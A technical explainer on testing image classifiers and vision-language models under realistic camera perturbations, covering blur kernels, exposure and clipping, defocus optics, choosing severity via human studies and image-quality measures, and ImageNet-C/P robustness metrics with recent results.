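$$K_{45^\circ} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{\text{sharpen}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac14 & 0 \\ -\tfrac14 & 2 & -\tfrac14 \\ 0 & -\tfrac14 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

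The weights in each of these kernels add up to 1. On a uniform wall of value $v$, the output is $v$ times the sum of the weights, so a sum of 1 leaves the wall unchanged. If the sum were 1.1, the blur would also brighten the image by 10%, and the test would mix two perturbations. An out-of-focus lens likewise spreads the light from each point without adding any. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) gives a formula for an oriented Gaussian, with a separate width along each axis, that could serve as a directional blur. Its centre weight is 1, so its weights add up to more than 1, and dividing them all by their sum keeps the blur from brightening the image.

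Near the image border, part of the blur kernel falls outside the image, so the tester has to choose values for the missing pixels. Repeating the edge pixels keeps a uniform image uniform, whereas padding with zeros darkens the edges of the blurred image.

### Four pixels under each change

The example here is a row of four pixels with an edge in the middle, $[0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8]$. The contrast and gamma changes use the formulas above, and the blur pads the row by repeating its first and last pixels.

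| Perturbation | New row | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness +0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 |
| Contrast 0.5 about 0.5 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.65, 0.65 | +0.15, +0.15, −0.15, −0.15 |
| Contrast 0.5 about 0.2585 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.53, 0.53 | +0.03, +0.03, −0.27, −0.27 |
| Gamma, p = 0.8 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.84, 0.84 | +0.08, +0.08, +0.04, +0.04 |
| Three-pixel box blur | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, +0.2, −0.2, 0 |

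The first two pixels start out equal. Changing brightness, contrast or gamma keeps them equal, but blur gives them different values because only the second pixel has a bright neighbour.

A three-pixel box blur and a horizontal motion blur of length 3 have the same kernel on a single row of pixels. They differ on a full image because the box blur also averages vertically, so it blurs horizontal stripes that the motion blur leaves unchanged.

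With zero padding, the blur would change the row by $[-0.07, +0.2, -0.2, -0.27]$, and the largest change would come from the artificial border. In a 224 × 224 image, a kernel 25 pixels wide reaches 12 pixels past the border, so zero padding could darken up to a fifth of all pixels.

### Exposure, clipping and linear light

The brightness formula is a poor model of a longer or shorter exposure. Sensor readings are roughly proportional to the light that arrives, and photographers measure exposure in stops, each of which doubles or halves that light. *PPISP* (Deutsch, Moënne-Loccoz and colleagues, 2026), a camera model for 3D reconstruction, therefore multiplies the linear light by $2^{\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the change in stops.

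If the camera then applies the exponent 1/2.2, a pixel value $x$ becomes

$$\left(2^{\Delta t} x^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2} = 2^{\Delta t/2.2}\, x.$$

One stop less light multiplies every pixel value by 0.73, which is the contrast formula with $\mu = 0$. The row $[0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8]$ changes by $[-0.05, -0.05, -0.22, -0.22]$, so the bright pixels lose four times as much as the dark ones, whereas a brightness shift would change them all by the same amount. Real tone curves aren't exact powers. Deutsch and colleagues combine an S-shaped curve with the gamma exponent, which makes the factor vary with the tone as well. *RAWild* (2026), a study of object detection in raw images, applies the exposure gain to linear data and samples the gain evenly in stops, because equal steps in perceived exposure correspond to equal ratios of light.

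In Liu and colleagues' experiments, exposure affected simulated robots more than noise, colour, tone or rounding did. With a fixed camera processor, one robot-control model completed 96.8% of its tasks in normal light, 59.6% in low light and 3.6% in extremely low light. Strong overexposure reduced its success rate to 21.8%. These models choose actions rather than labels, so the numbers don't apply to classifiers, but the results are a good reason to include exposure in a camera test.

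Pixel values also have a maximum, which here is 1, so adding 0.3 to the four-pixel row clips the bright pair from 1.1 to 1. The row becomes $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 1]$, and the step in the middle shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5, so the brightness shift has also lowered the contrast. Subtracting 0.3 afterwards gives $[0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7]$, because clipping has erased the bright pair's original values. Clipping can also change colours. *Unified RAW Image Exposure Correction and Restoration* (2026) notes that in bright areas the red and blue channels often remain less saturated than green. Once green reaches its limit, more light can raise only red and blue, which changes the colour.

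Blur in a camera also happens in linear light, before the tone curve. Converting the row to linear light with the exponent 2.2, averaging three pixels and converting back gives $[0.2, 0.51, 0.67, 0.8]$, where the simple blur gave $[0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8]$. The bright side spreads further into the dark side. The difference between the two methods is much larger when highlights are clipped. Suppose a lamp one pixel wide is ten times as bright as the sensor's maximum, on a black background. A three-pixel blur in the lens puts 3.3 times the maximum on each of three pixels, so all three come out white. Blurring the finished photograph, where the lamp has the value 1, gives three dark grey pixels of 0.33.

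The order of operations therefore matters, although some pairs can be swapped. A blur whose weights add up to 1 gives the same result before or after a brightness shift or contrast scaling, as long as no pixel value clips and the padding repeats the edge. Brightness and contrast can't be swapped with each other. Halving the contrast about 0.5 and then adding 0.1 turns a pixel value of 0.2 into 0.45, while the opposite order gives 0.4. Gamma and blur can't be swapped either, as the linear-light example shows.

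A tester with raw files can apply the changes directly to the sensor data, before the camera processes it. Cui and colleagues do this in RAW-Bench with 17 kinds of corruption. For a tester with only finished images, the closest substitute is to roughly undo the tone curve, apply the exposure change or blur, and process the image again. Liu and colleagues prepared part of their test data from ordinary images this way. This method can't recover clipped highlights, and the result depends on the assumed camera. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide even built changes that fooled a classifier behind one camera processor but not behind others.

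### Why one kernel is rarely enough

A convolution blurs the whole picture equally, but defocus depends on distance. For a simple thin lens, the radius of the blur disc on the sensor is

$$c = R\,\frac{|S_2 - S_1|}{S_2}\cdot\frac{f}{S_1 - f},$$

where $R$ is the radius of the aperture, $f$ the focal length, $S_1$ the distance in focus and $S_2$ the distance to the object. Take a 50 mm lens with an aperture 25 mm wide, focused at 2 m. An object at 2 m is sharp. At 4 m the blur disc has a radius of 0.16 mm, and at 1 m it has a radius of 0.32 mm. If the sensor is 36 mm wide and the tester shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels across, these radii are about one and two pixels. A single photograph can contain all three distances, and no single kernel describes it.

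Lee, Kim and Cho (2026) model defocus blur in detail in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*. They divide each scene into layers by depth, blur each layer with a kernel computed from one of 700 real lens designs, and combine the layers from back to front. They do this in linear light and add energy to saturated highlights. They then add sensor noise and run the result through a simulated image processor.

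To find out which parts of the simulation matter, they trained networks to remove blur, leaving out one part each time, and tested them on real out-of-focus photographs. Training on Gaussian kernels instead of lens kernels raised the squared pixel error by roughly 70%. Blurring finished images, without the simulated processor and noise, raised it by about a third. Using a single depth raised it by only about 5%, but the restored images had visible faults near object edges. These results are for removing blur, and a classifier might be less sensitive to the difference.

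Lens blur also varies within the frame and between colours. *Unsupervised Imaging Inverse Problems with Diffusion Distribution Matching* (2025) distinguishes defocus, which varies with scene depth, from lens aberrations, which vary with position in the image. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) writes aberration as a separate convolution for each small patch $p$ and colour channel $c$, plus noise:

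$$y^{p,c} = x^{p,c} * K^{p,c} + n.$$

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations*, tested whether the type of optical blur matters to classifiers. They matched the size of several aberration kernels to the defocus disc of Hendrycks and Dietterich, then ranked 50 ImageNet classifiers by accuracy under each kind of blur. The average agreement with the disc ranking was only 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Without the models trained specially for robustness, agreement rose to around 0.3 for most aberrations, but it was 0.06 for coma, which smears points into comet shapes. Müller and colleagues conclude that disc blur is only a weak proxy for other optical blur. However, the 50 models were the best ones under disc blur, and some of the changes in ranking may reflect small differences between similar scores.

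They also assembled kernels from 100 real lenses, each sampled at five distances from the centre. These kernels still leave out depth, flare, sensor noise and the image processor, and they blur finished images, so using real lens designs doesn't by itself make the whole test realistic.

Light falls off unevenly too. Most lenses darken the corners of the picture, an effect called vignetting, which Deutsch and colleagues model by multiplying the linear light by

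$$v(r) = 1 + \alpha_1 r^2 + \alpha_2 r^4 + \alpha_3 r^6,$$

clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where $r$ is the distance from the optical centre. If $r = 1$ at the corners, $\alpha_1 = -0.3$ and the other coefficients are zero, the corners receive 70% of the light. After gamma correction, their pixel values are about 15% lower. Shadows and side lighting need a different multiplier for each scene, because they depend on the shapes of the objects and the position of the lamp.

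### Learning a perturbation set from pairs

Some changes have no convenient formula, but a tester may be able to photograph them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, an original $x$ and a changed version $\tilde{x}$. They train one network to compress the change into a short list of numbers $z$, and a second network $g$, the generator, to reconstruct $\tilde{x}$ from $x$ and $z$. Training also keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. The generator then defines a perturbation set:

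$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

This is a perturbation family whose parameters the network has learned. The bound $\varepsilon$ now limits the code and not the pixels.

Wong and Kolter propose checking that the set contains an image close to the real $\tilde{x}$ and that random draws from the set make the real $\tilde{x}$ reasonably likely. They prove that good enough training ensures both, with error bounds that depend on how low the training loss gets. They also caution that zero error may be impossible to reach in practice.

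The theorem allows the set to contain unrealistic images. For example, the set of all possible images would pass the first check perfectly, since it contains every real photograph. The second check discourages overly large sets, but it doesn't show that each generated image keeps its label, so somebody still has to look at the counterexamples. The theorem also doesn't cover kinds of change that are missing from the pairs.

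For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used the strongest setting of 12 corruptions, including blur. The closest image in the set $S(x)$ differed from the real corrupted image by 0.005 on average. If that is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by 0.07, more than twice the common pixel-wise bound. A proof that a classifier is correct throughout $S(x)$ would then cover an image close to the real corrupted one, but might not cover the real one.

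The radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 were chosen to contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes, so even the largest excludes a quarter of them. An ordinary network classified 67.0% of the real corrupted images correctly, but its accuracy was only 17.8% when an attack searched for the worst case within the middle radius. This search explains at least part of the drop, but generated images that no camera would produce may also explain some of it.

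They also learned a lighting set from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and used it to train networks that label the materials in an image. Networks trained on the photographs alone had 27.1% accuracy under the worst lighting an attack could find at the largest radius. Training on attacked images raised this to 35.4%.

Similar collections now exist for exposure. The dataset in *Unified RAW Image Exposure Correction and Restoration* has 1,784 pairs from 223 real scenes, which could serve the same purpose. Defocus is harder. Photographers usually make a sharp and a blurred version by changing the aperture, but Lee and colleagues found that such pairs often also differ in brightness and alignment, and that some of the "sharp" images are still slightly blurred. A generator trained on these pairs would learn those differences as part of the blur.

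## Choosing how strong each perturbation should be

To use a formula such as $x + \beta$ as a test, testers must choose a range for $\beta$. Almost any classifier passes if the range is too narrow, while too wide a range includes images that no person could label. Testers can take the range from measured operating conditions, experiments on human recognition, an image-quality measure, or the severity levels of an existing benchmark.

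### Measured operating conditions

If the classifier will be used with a known camera, the tester can measure the conditions that camera encounters. The speed of the fastest objects and the exposure time determine the longest motion blur. A log of light levels gives the range of exposures and how often each occurs, which the tester needs for a realistic average, but it contains only the conditions that occurred while it ran.

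Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, call haze, blur and contrast changes "contextually relevant" perturbations, because an engineer can compare them with the conditions where the system will operate. Their tool gives each effect a level $h$ from 0 to 1 and looks for the level at which a classifier first gets an image wrong. Haze mixes each pixel with a haze colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-h)\,x + hC.$$

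Their contrast formula multiplies each pixel's distance from mid-grey by $1/(1-h)$, so $h = 0.5$ doubles the contrast, and then clips the result. For blur, the width of the Gaussian kernel is proportional to $h$.

Of six classifiers trained on German speed-limit signs, the most accurate scored 98.8% on clean images, and a second network of the same type scored 98.4%. The second network did better once haze exceeded about 0.7, and also under raised contrast, so the better choice depends on where the signs will be. Pixel-wise and haze tests can also rank models in opposite orders. For one sign, the smallest pixel-wise change that fooled two simpler models was 0.002 for model 1A and 0.006 for model 1B, which favours 1B. But 1A withstood haze up to 0.623, and 1B only up to 0.525.

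The level $h$ is a proxy for haze density that a tester can roughly convert to visibility. In uniform haze, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and one common definition of visibility $V$ is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. For an object at distance $d$, this gives $h = 1 - 0.02^{d/V}$. If the sign is 50 metres away, model 1A fails when visibility drops to about 200 metres, and 1B at about 260 metres. The conversion strictly applies to linear light, so these distances are only approximate for finished images, but a road engineer can check them against weather records, which isn't possible with $h = 0.623$ alone.

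A single limit per image can also mislead, because a classifier that fails at one perturbation strength may be correct at a higher one. *DeepCert* reports a CIFAR-10 image that was misclassified at a haze level of 0.0723, classified correctly at 0.18, and misclassified again at 0.365. The tool's quick search starts at 0.5 and repeatedly halves the interval, so it missed the lower band of failures and reported 0.365. A formal verification tool found the lower band.

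### What people can still recognise

At $h = 1$, every sign is a plain patch of the haze colour. Two of the networks in *DeepCert* classified that patch as one particular speed limit, so their accuracy on that class hardly fell as the haze thickened. High accuracy at $h = 1$ does not show robustness, because the sign is no longer visible.

One way to avoid this is to measure where people begin to fail. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed photographs to about 2,000 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained a car. The transformations included brightness, contrast, defocus blur and Gaussian noise. A fixed parameter value was a poor measure of strength, because the same brightness increase can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph. Hu and colleagues therefore used Visual Information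 Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined the visual change as

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\; 1 - \text{VIF}).$$

A value of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means nothing useful is left. The threshold is the value at which human accuracy dropped significantly. For ImageNet photographs, it was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.87 for brightness and 0.77 for contrast. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the brightness and contrast thresholds were 0.78 and 0.63, so a threshold from one image collection does not apply to another.

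These thresholds also depend on the task. A blur that leaves a car recognisable would probably make two breeds of dog indistinguishable. The statistical rule matters too, because a larger experiment can detect a smaller drop in accuracy and would tend to give a lower threshold. People with more than a fifth of a second to look might tolerate stronger perturbations.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 16 categories, 14 kinds of corruption and 7,718 people. Under every corruption, human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then quickly. The curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were those for five kinds of blur, so one human experiment can set the range for several similar effects. Motion blur was not among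 those five and needs its own experiment.

Human performance is a sensible minimum, but models can do better. The three best models in this comparison were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise when $\Delta_v$ exceeded 0.85. A tester who wants to find a model's limits may include perturbations this strong, but should report them separately from the range in which people succeed.

### Image-quality measures

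Human experiments are slow, so many testers use a formula that compares the changed image with the original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower value means a stronger change. A uniform brightness shift of 0.2 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 have almost the same Euclidean length, so, ignoring clipping, both have an MSE of about 0.04 and a PSNR of $10\log_{10} 25 \approx 14$ dB. PSNR can't tell the two apart because it ignores how the changes are arranged.

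Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, to measure the loss of structure instead. It compares small windows of the two images, usually 11 × 11 pixels with more weight at the centre. Let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the means in the two windows, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows have light and dark areas in the same places. SSIM is the product of a luminance, a contrast and a structure term:

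$$l = \frac{2\mu\mu' + C_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma\sigma' + C_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xx'} + C_3}{\sigma\sigma' + C_3}.$$

The constants prevent division by zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, they are usually 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

The table applies these formulas to a patch with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The noise row gives expected values without clipping, and the contrast row scales the patch around its own mean.

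| Change | PSNR | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift of 0.2 | 14 dB | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 14 dB | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Contrast halved | 26 dB | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |

SSIM gives the brightness shift and the noise different scores because the shift changes only the patch's mean. Halving the contrast is much milder than the brightness shift by PSNR, but more severe by SSIM.

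*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) explains that SSIM's luminance and contrast terms respond mainly to relative change. If the patch's mean were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same shift of 0.2 would lower its SSIM to 0.60. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that this becomes misleading near black. A black image and one with the value 2/255 are almost impossible to tell apart by eye, yet their SSIM is only 0.62. SSIM can also miss obvious changes of colour because images are usually converted to grey first.

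A third measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations inside it:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \big\| w_l \odot (a_{l,p} - a'_{l,p}) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $a_{l,p}$ and $a'_{l,p}$ are the normalized activations for the two images at layer $l$ and position $p$, $N_l$ is the number of positions, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of which images look more alike. A higher LPIPS value means a stronger change. LPIPS often matches human judgement better than PSNR, but the strength it assigns depends on the features one particular network has learned.

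With any of these measures, the tester must decide whether to match strength for each image or on average. Blur leaves an image of a plain wall unchanged, so the PSNR is infinite at every kernel width and no kernel can bring it down to 22 dB. Matching the average over a test set avoids this, but some images will then change much more than others.

### Severity levels from a benchmark

Reusing a benchmark's levels is the quickest choice, and it makes the results comparable with published ones. Later work often takes its ranges from ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows ImageNet-C in choosing its ranges and describes them as realistic image editing. But the wide use of these levels doesn't show that a particular camera will produce them.

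The levels also match human vision unevenly. Hu and colleagues found that the brightness levels in ImageNet-C exceed what people tolerate, while those for Gaussian noise and defocus blur don't reach that limit. Shen and colleagues divided the $\Delta_v$ scale into 40 equal parts and counted how many contained at least 20 benchmark images. The share that did ranged from 33% for motion blur to 59% for brightness. Almost all the noise images were in the upper half of the scale. This affected the rankings. One network did better than a variant of itself on the benchmark's Gaussian noise but worse over the full range.

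Becker and colleagues measured the levels directly. They first sorted each degradation by its cause (the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing, or a fault in data transfer) and its visible effect (noise, blur, a change of illumination, or one of eight others). Different kinds of blur therefore share an effect but not a cause, so there is no reason to expect their strength to vary in the same way. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments are a matter of convention, because real degradations can have mixed causes.

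They then applied each degradation to photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, and averaged the three quality measures. These are the PSNR values, in decibels, for some of the ImageNet-C-style effects:

| Effect | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
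| Gaussian blur | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Motion blur | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Contrast | 16.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |

By this measure, contrast at level 1 changes the image more than defocus blur at level 5. The steps are also uneven. From the first level to the last, the measure drops by 12 dB for brightness but only 4 dB for defocus blur. Some effects even get weaker as the level rises, such as frost between levels 3 and 4. "Severity 3" therefore doesn't mean the same amount of damage for different effects.

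Perturbations with the same name can have different severity scales. Becker and colleagues compared the Gaussian blur of ImageNet-C with the one used to train ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality. Level 1 in ImageNet-C has a PSNR of 27.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.17. The closest match in the ARNIQA set is level 3, at 27.4 dB and 0.16, while its level 1 leaves the image unchanged. At level 5 the two blurs are again close in PSNR, at 20.8 and 21.3 dB. However, their published SSIM losses, $1 - \text{SSIM}$, are 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other, so the two sets of SSIM values are probably not on the same scale.

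The COCO-Degradation benchmark applies 59 degradations at five levels to 5,000 photographs and measures how much worse object detectors become at finding and labelling objects. The main detector was YOLOv10-m, and three others served as a check. Degradations at the same level had very different effects depending on their source. ImageNet-C-style degradations generally did more harm than image-quality distortions, and simulated camera and system faults sometimes made detection fail abruptly.

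Comparing ImageNet-C with the image-quality distortions needs care, because the measurements suggest faults in the software. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise and colour shift, have the capped PSNR of 50 dB at every level, which suggests that they left the images unchanged. If so, a detector that withstands them has not shown any robustness. Linear contrast has a PSNR of about 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4 but 37 dB at level 3. The lower value means a typical change of 0.9 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, although a mid-grey pixel can't change by more than 0.5. Measuring the strength of every level before running the classifier would catch errors like these with little effort.

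### Comparing weaknesses across effects

A classifier that scores 60% under level-3 noise and 70% under level-3 contrast isn't necessarily weaker against noise, because the two changes may differ in strength. In Becker and colleagues' figures, the noise is milder by PSNR (15.8 against 14.4 dB), which would make the classifier seem especially sensitive to it. But the noise is stronger by LPIPS (0.51 against 0.34), which might explain the lower score by itself.

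Because some corruptions are harder to classify than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each one by those of AlexNet, an older network. The result shows whether a classifier handles noise better than AlexNet did, but it doesn't put noise and contrast on a common scale of strength.

Comparing the effects of two perturbations makes sense if their strength ranges come from the same source. If the ranges for noise and contrast come from a camera's logs, the tester can tell which will reduce the classifier's accuracy more when it is used with that camera. Ending both ranges where people begin to fail lets the tester see under which perturbation the classifier falls further short of human performance. Comparing two classifiers under one perturbation is simpler because both receive the same images, though a different classifier may do better at another strength.

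## Measuring average accuracy and whether noise results carry over

After choosing the strength of each perturbation, a tester can apply it to a large set of images and count the correct answers. Many such tests follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It measures each classifier's average-case accuracy on the same altered images.

### The ImageNet-C protocol

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light particles) and impulse noise (which sets scattered pixels to extreme values). The blur group contains defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. Brightness is in the weather group with snow, frost and fog, while contrast is in the digital group with elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Group averages therefore combine brightness and contrast results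 with those for other corruptions, such as snow and compression.

With five severities per type, each of the 50,000 validation photographs appears in 75 altered versions, which makes 3.75 million images in all. Some types also vary at random within a severity. For example, every photograph gets its own fog cloud.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the benchmark's corruptions, and ask them to say so if they do, because the benchmark should measure how a classifier handles unfamiliar changes. An engineer who knows that the camera will blur images has good reason to train on blur, but the blur score is then poor evidence of how the classifier will handle unforeseen changes.

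To summarize the results, let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares this with the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

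ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has a corruption error, measured relative to AlexNet's error, of 57% for brightness, 71% for contrast, 75% for defocus blur and 80% for Gaussian noise. On clean images, its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. Its relative lead over AlexNet is therefore about the same under brightness changes as on clean images, but less than half as large under Gaussian noise.

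Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet, and possibly a decline. But the relative version can make a poor classifier look good. A classifier that guesses at random on clean images gets no worse under corruption, so its relative error is zero.

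### What an average hides

The invented error rates below are for a baseline and two classifiers on four types of perturbation.

| | Noise | Defocus blur | Brightness | Contrast | Mean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 80% | 40% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Classifier A | 45% | 40% | 20% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Classifier B | 18% | 24% | 12% | 84% | 34.5% | 50% |

A and B have the same mCE, and B has a slightly lower mean error. But B gets 84% of the contrast-altered images wrong, which is worse than the baseline. Anyone who chose B based on the last two columns would get poor results in haze, which reduces contrast.

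The mix of corruptions in ImageNet-C adds to the problem. Three of its 15 corruption types are noise and four are blur, while brightness and contrast are one type each. A training method can cut the error on every noise type by 10 points and raise the contrast error by 30 points without changing the mean error.

Averaging over severities also hides how error changes with severity. A classifier with errors of 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% as blur increases has the same mean error as one with 50% at every level, but only the first is usable in mild blur.

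Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark gives all 15 corruptions the same weight. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate under noise and 50% accurate under blur. Its average with equal weights is 70%, but if blur is nine times as common as noise in a particular camera's images, its expected accuracy is 54%. A tester with a log of operating conditions can compute this weighted average, but should still publish the result for each type and severity because another user's camera will need different weights.

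### Counting changed answers

The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a classifier's prediction changes as an image changes slightly. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a brightness sequence, each frame is slightly different in brightness from the one before. The ten kinds of sequence include Gaussian noise, motion blur and brightness, but not contrast or defocus.

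For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j) \ne f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

The flip rate is a classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of perturbation. Noise sequences have no natural order, so for these sequences the benchmark compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one.

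That exception makes the unscaled numbers hard to compare. If a classifier answers correctly on the first 16 frames of a 31-frame sequence and gives the same wrong answer on the remaining 15, this counts as one flip in 30 comparisons (3%) in a brightness sequence but 15 flips (50%) in a noise sequence.

Counting flips requires no labels, so an engineer can do it on ordinary footage from the camera. However, it measures stability rather than accuracy, so a classifier that gives every frame the same label would have no flips even if that label were wrong.

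### Results for recent models

Many current systems start from a vision foundation model, a large network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. Liu and colleagues tested six of these models, from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families, under nine kinds of perturbation.

Their main measure, DivergenceRadius, needs no labels. They scale every embedding to length 1, compute the embeddings of many altered versions of one image, and find the smallest ball that contains them all:

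$$r(x) = \min_{c}\, \max_{\theta}\, \big\| g(T(x;\theta)) - c \big\|_2 .$$

Here $g$ is the foundation model and $c$ is the centre of the ball. The radius is 0 if the perturbation never changes the embedding and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. In a trial with JPEG compression, five evenly spaced settings gave nearly the full radius, whereas random sampling needed about 20. For families with one parameter, an even grid is probably better, because random draws can leave gaps and often miss the ends of the range.

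A model that gave every image the same embedding would have a perfect radius of 0 but be useless, so the measure only makes sense alongside accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy for two classifiers. One uses CLIP "zero-shot", meaning it picks the label whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding, without any labelled training images. The other is a single layer trained on top of DINO v2. For both, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. The table shows the drop in percentage points, averaged over settings, on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of food photographs.

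| Perturbation | CLIP, ImageNet | DINO v2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINO v2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |

Both kinds of blur lower accuracy more than noise does in every column, and contrast changes lower it the least. On ImageNet, defocus lowers accuracy three to five times as much as noise, so using noise results to estimate the harm from defocus would give a figure that is far too low. The table shows that blur is the bigger problem within the ranges Liu and colleagues consider realistic, but it doesn't prove that these models are inherently more sensitive to blur, because the ranges aren't matched in strength.

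DINO v2 looks much more robust than CLIP to defocus blur on ImageNet when measured by percentage points of accuracy lost, but less robust when measured by the relative increase in errors. DINO v2 made few errors without blur, so a loss of 4.4 points raised its error rate by a third, from 13.4% to 17.8%. CLIP's error rate rose by about a quarter.

#### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests them with 42 perturbations, each at three severities, plus seven changes with no severity levels, such as flipping the image. Its main comparison covers nine models with downloadable weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters, so it is only a rough guide to the strongest commercial models. The test uses 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly depend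 on what the picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which need specialist knowledge and more reasoning.

On MMBench, glass blur at the lowest severity lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Darkening and lower contrast were not among the five most harmful perturbations for any model at any severity, even though their strongest settings used a factor of 0.1. If the software multiplies pixel values by that factor, white becomes dark grey and only about 26 of the 256 brightness levels remain. Edges stay in place, though, and differences between neighbouring pixels shrink in proportion, whereas glass blur moves pixels around and breaks up the edges.

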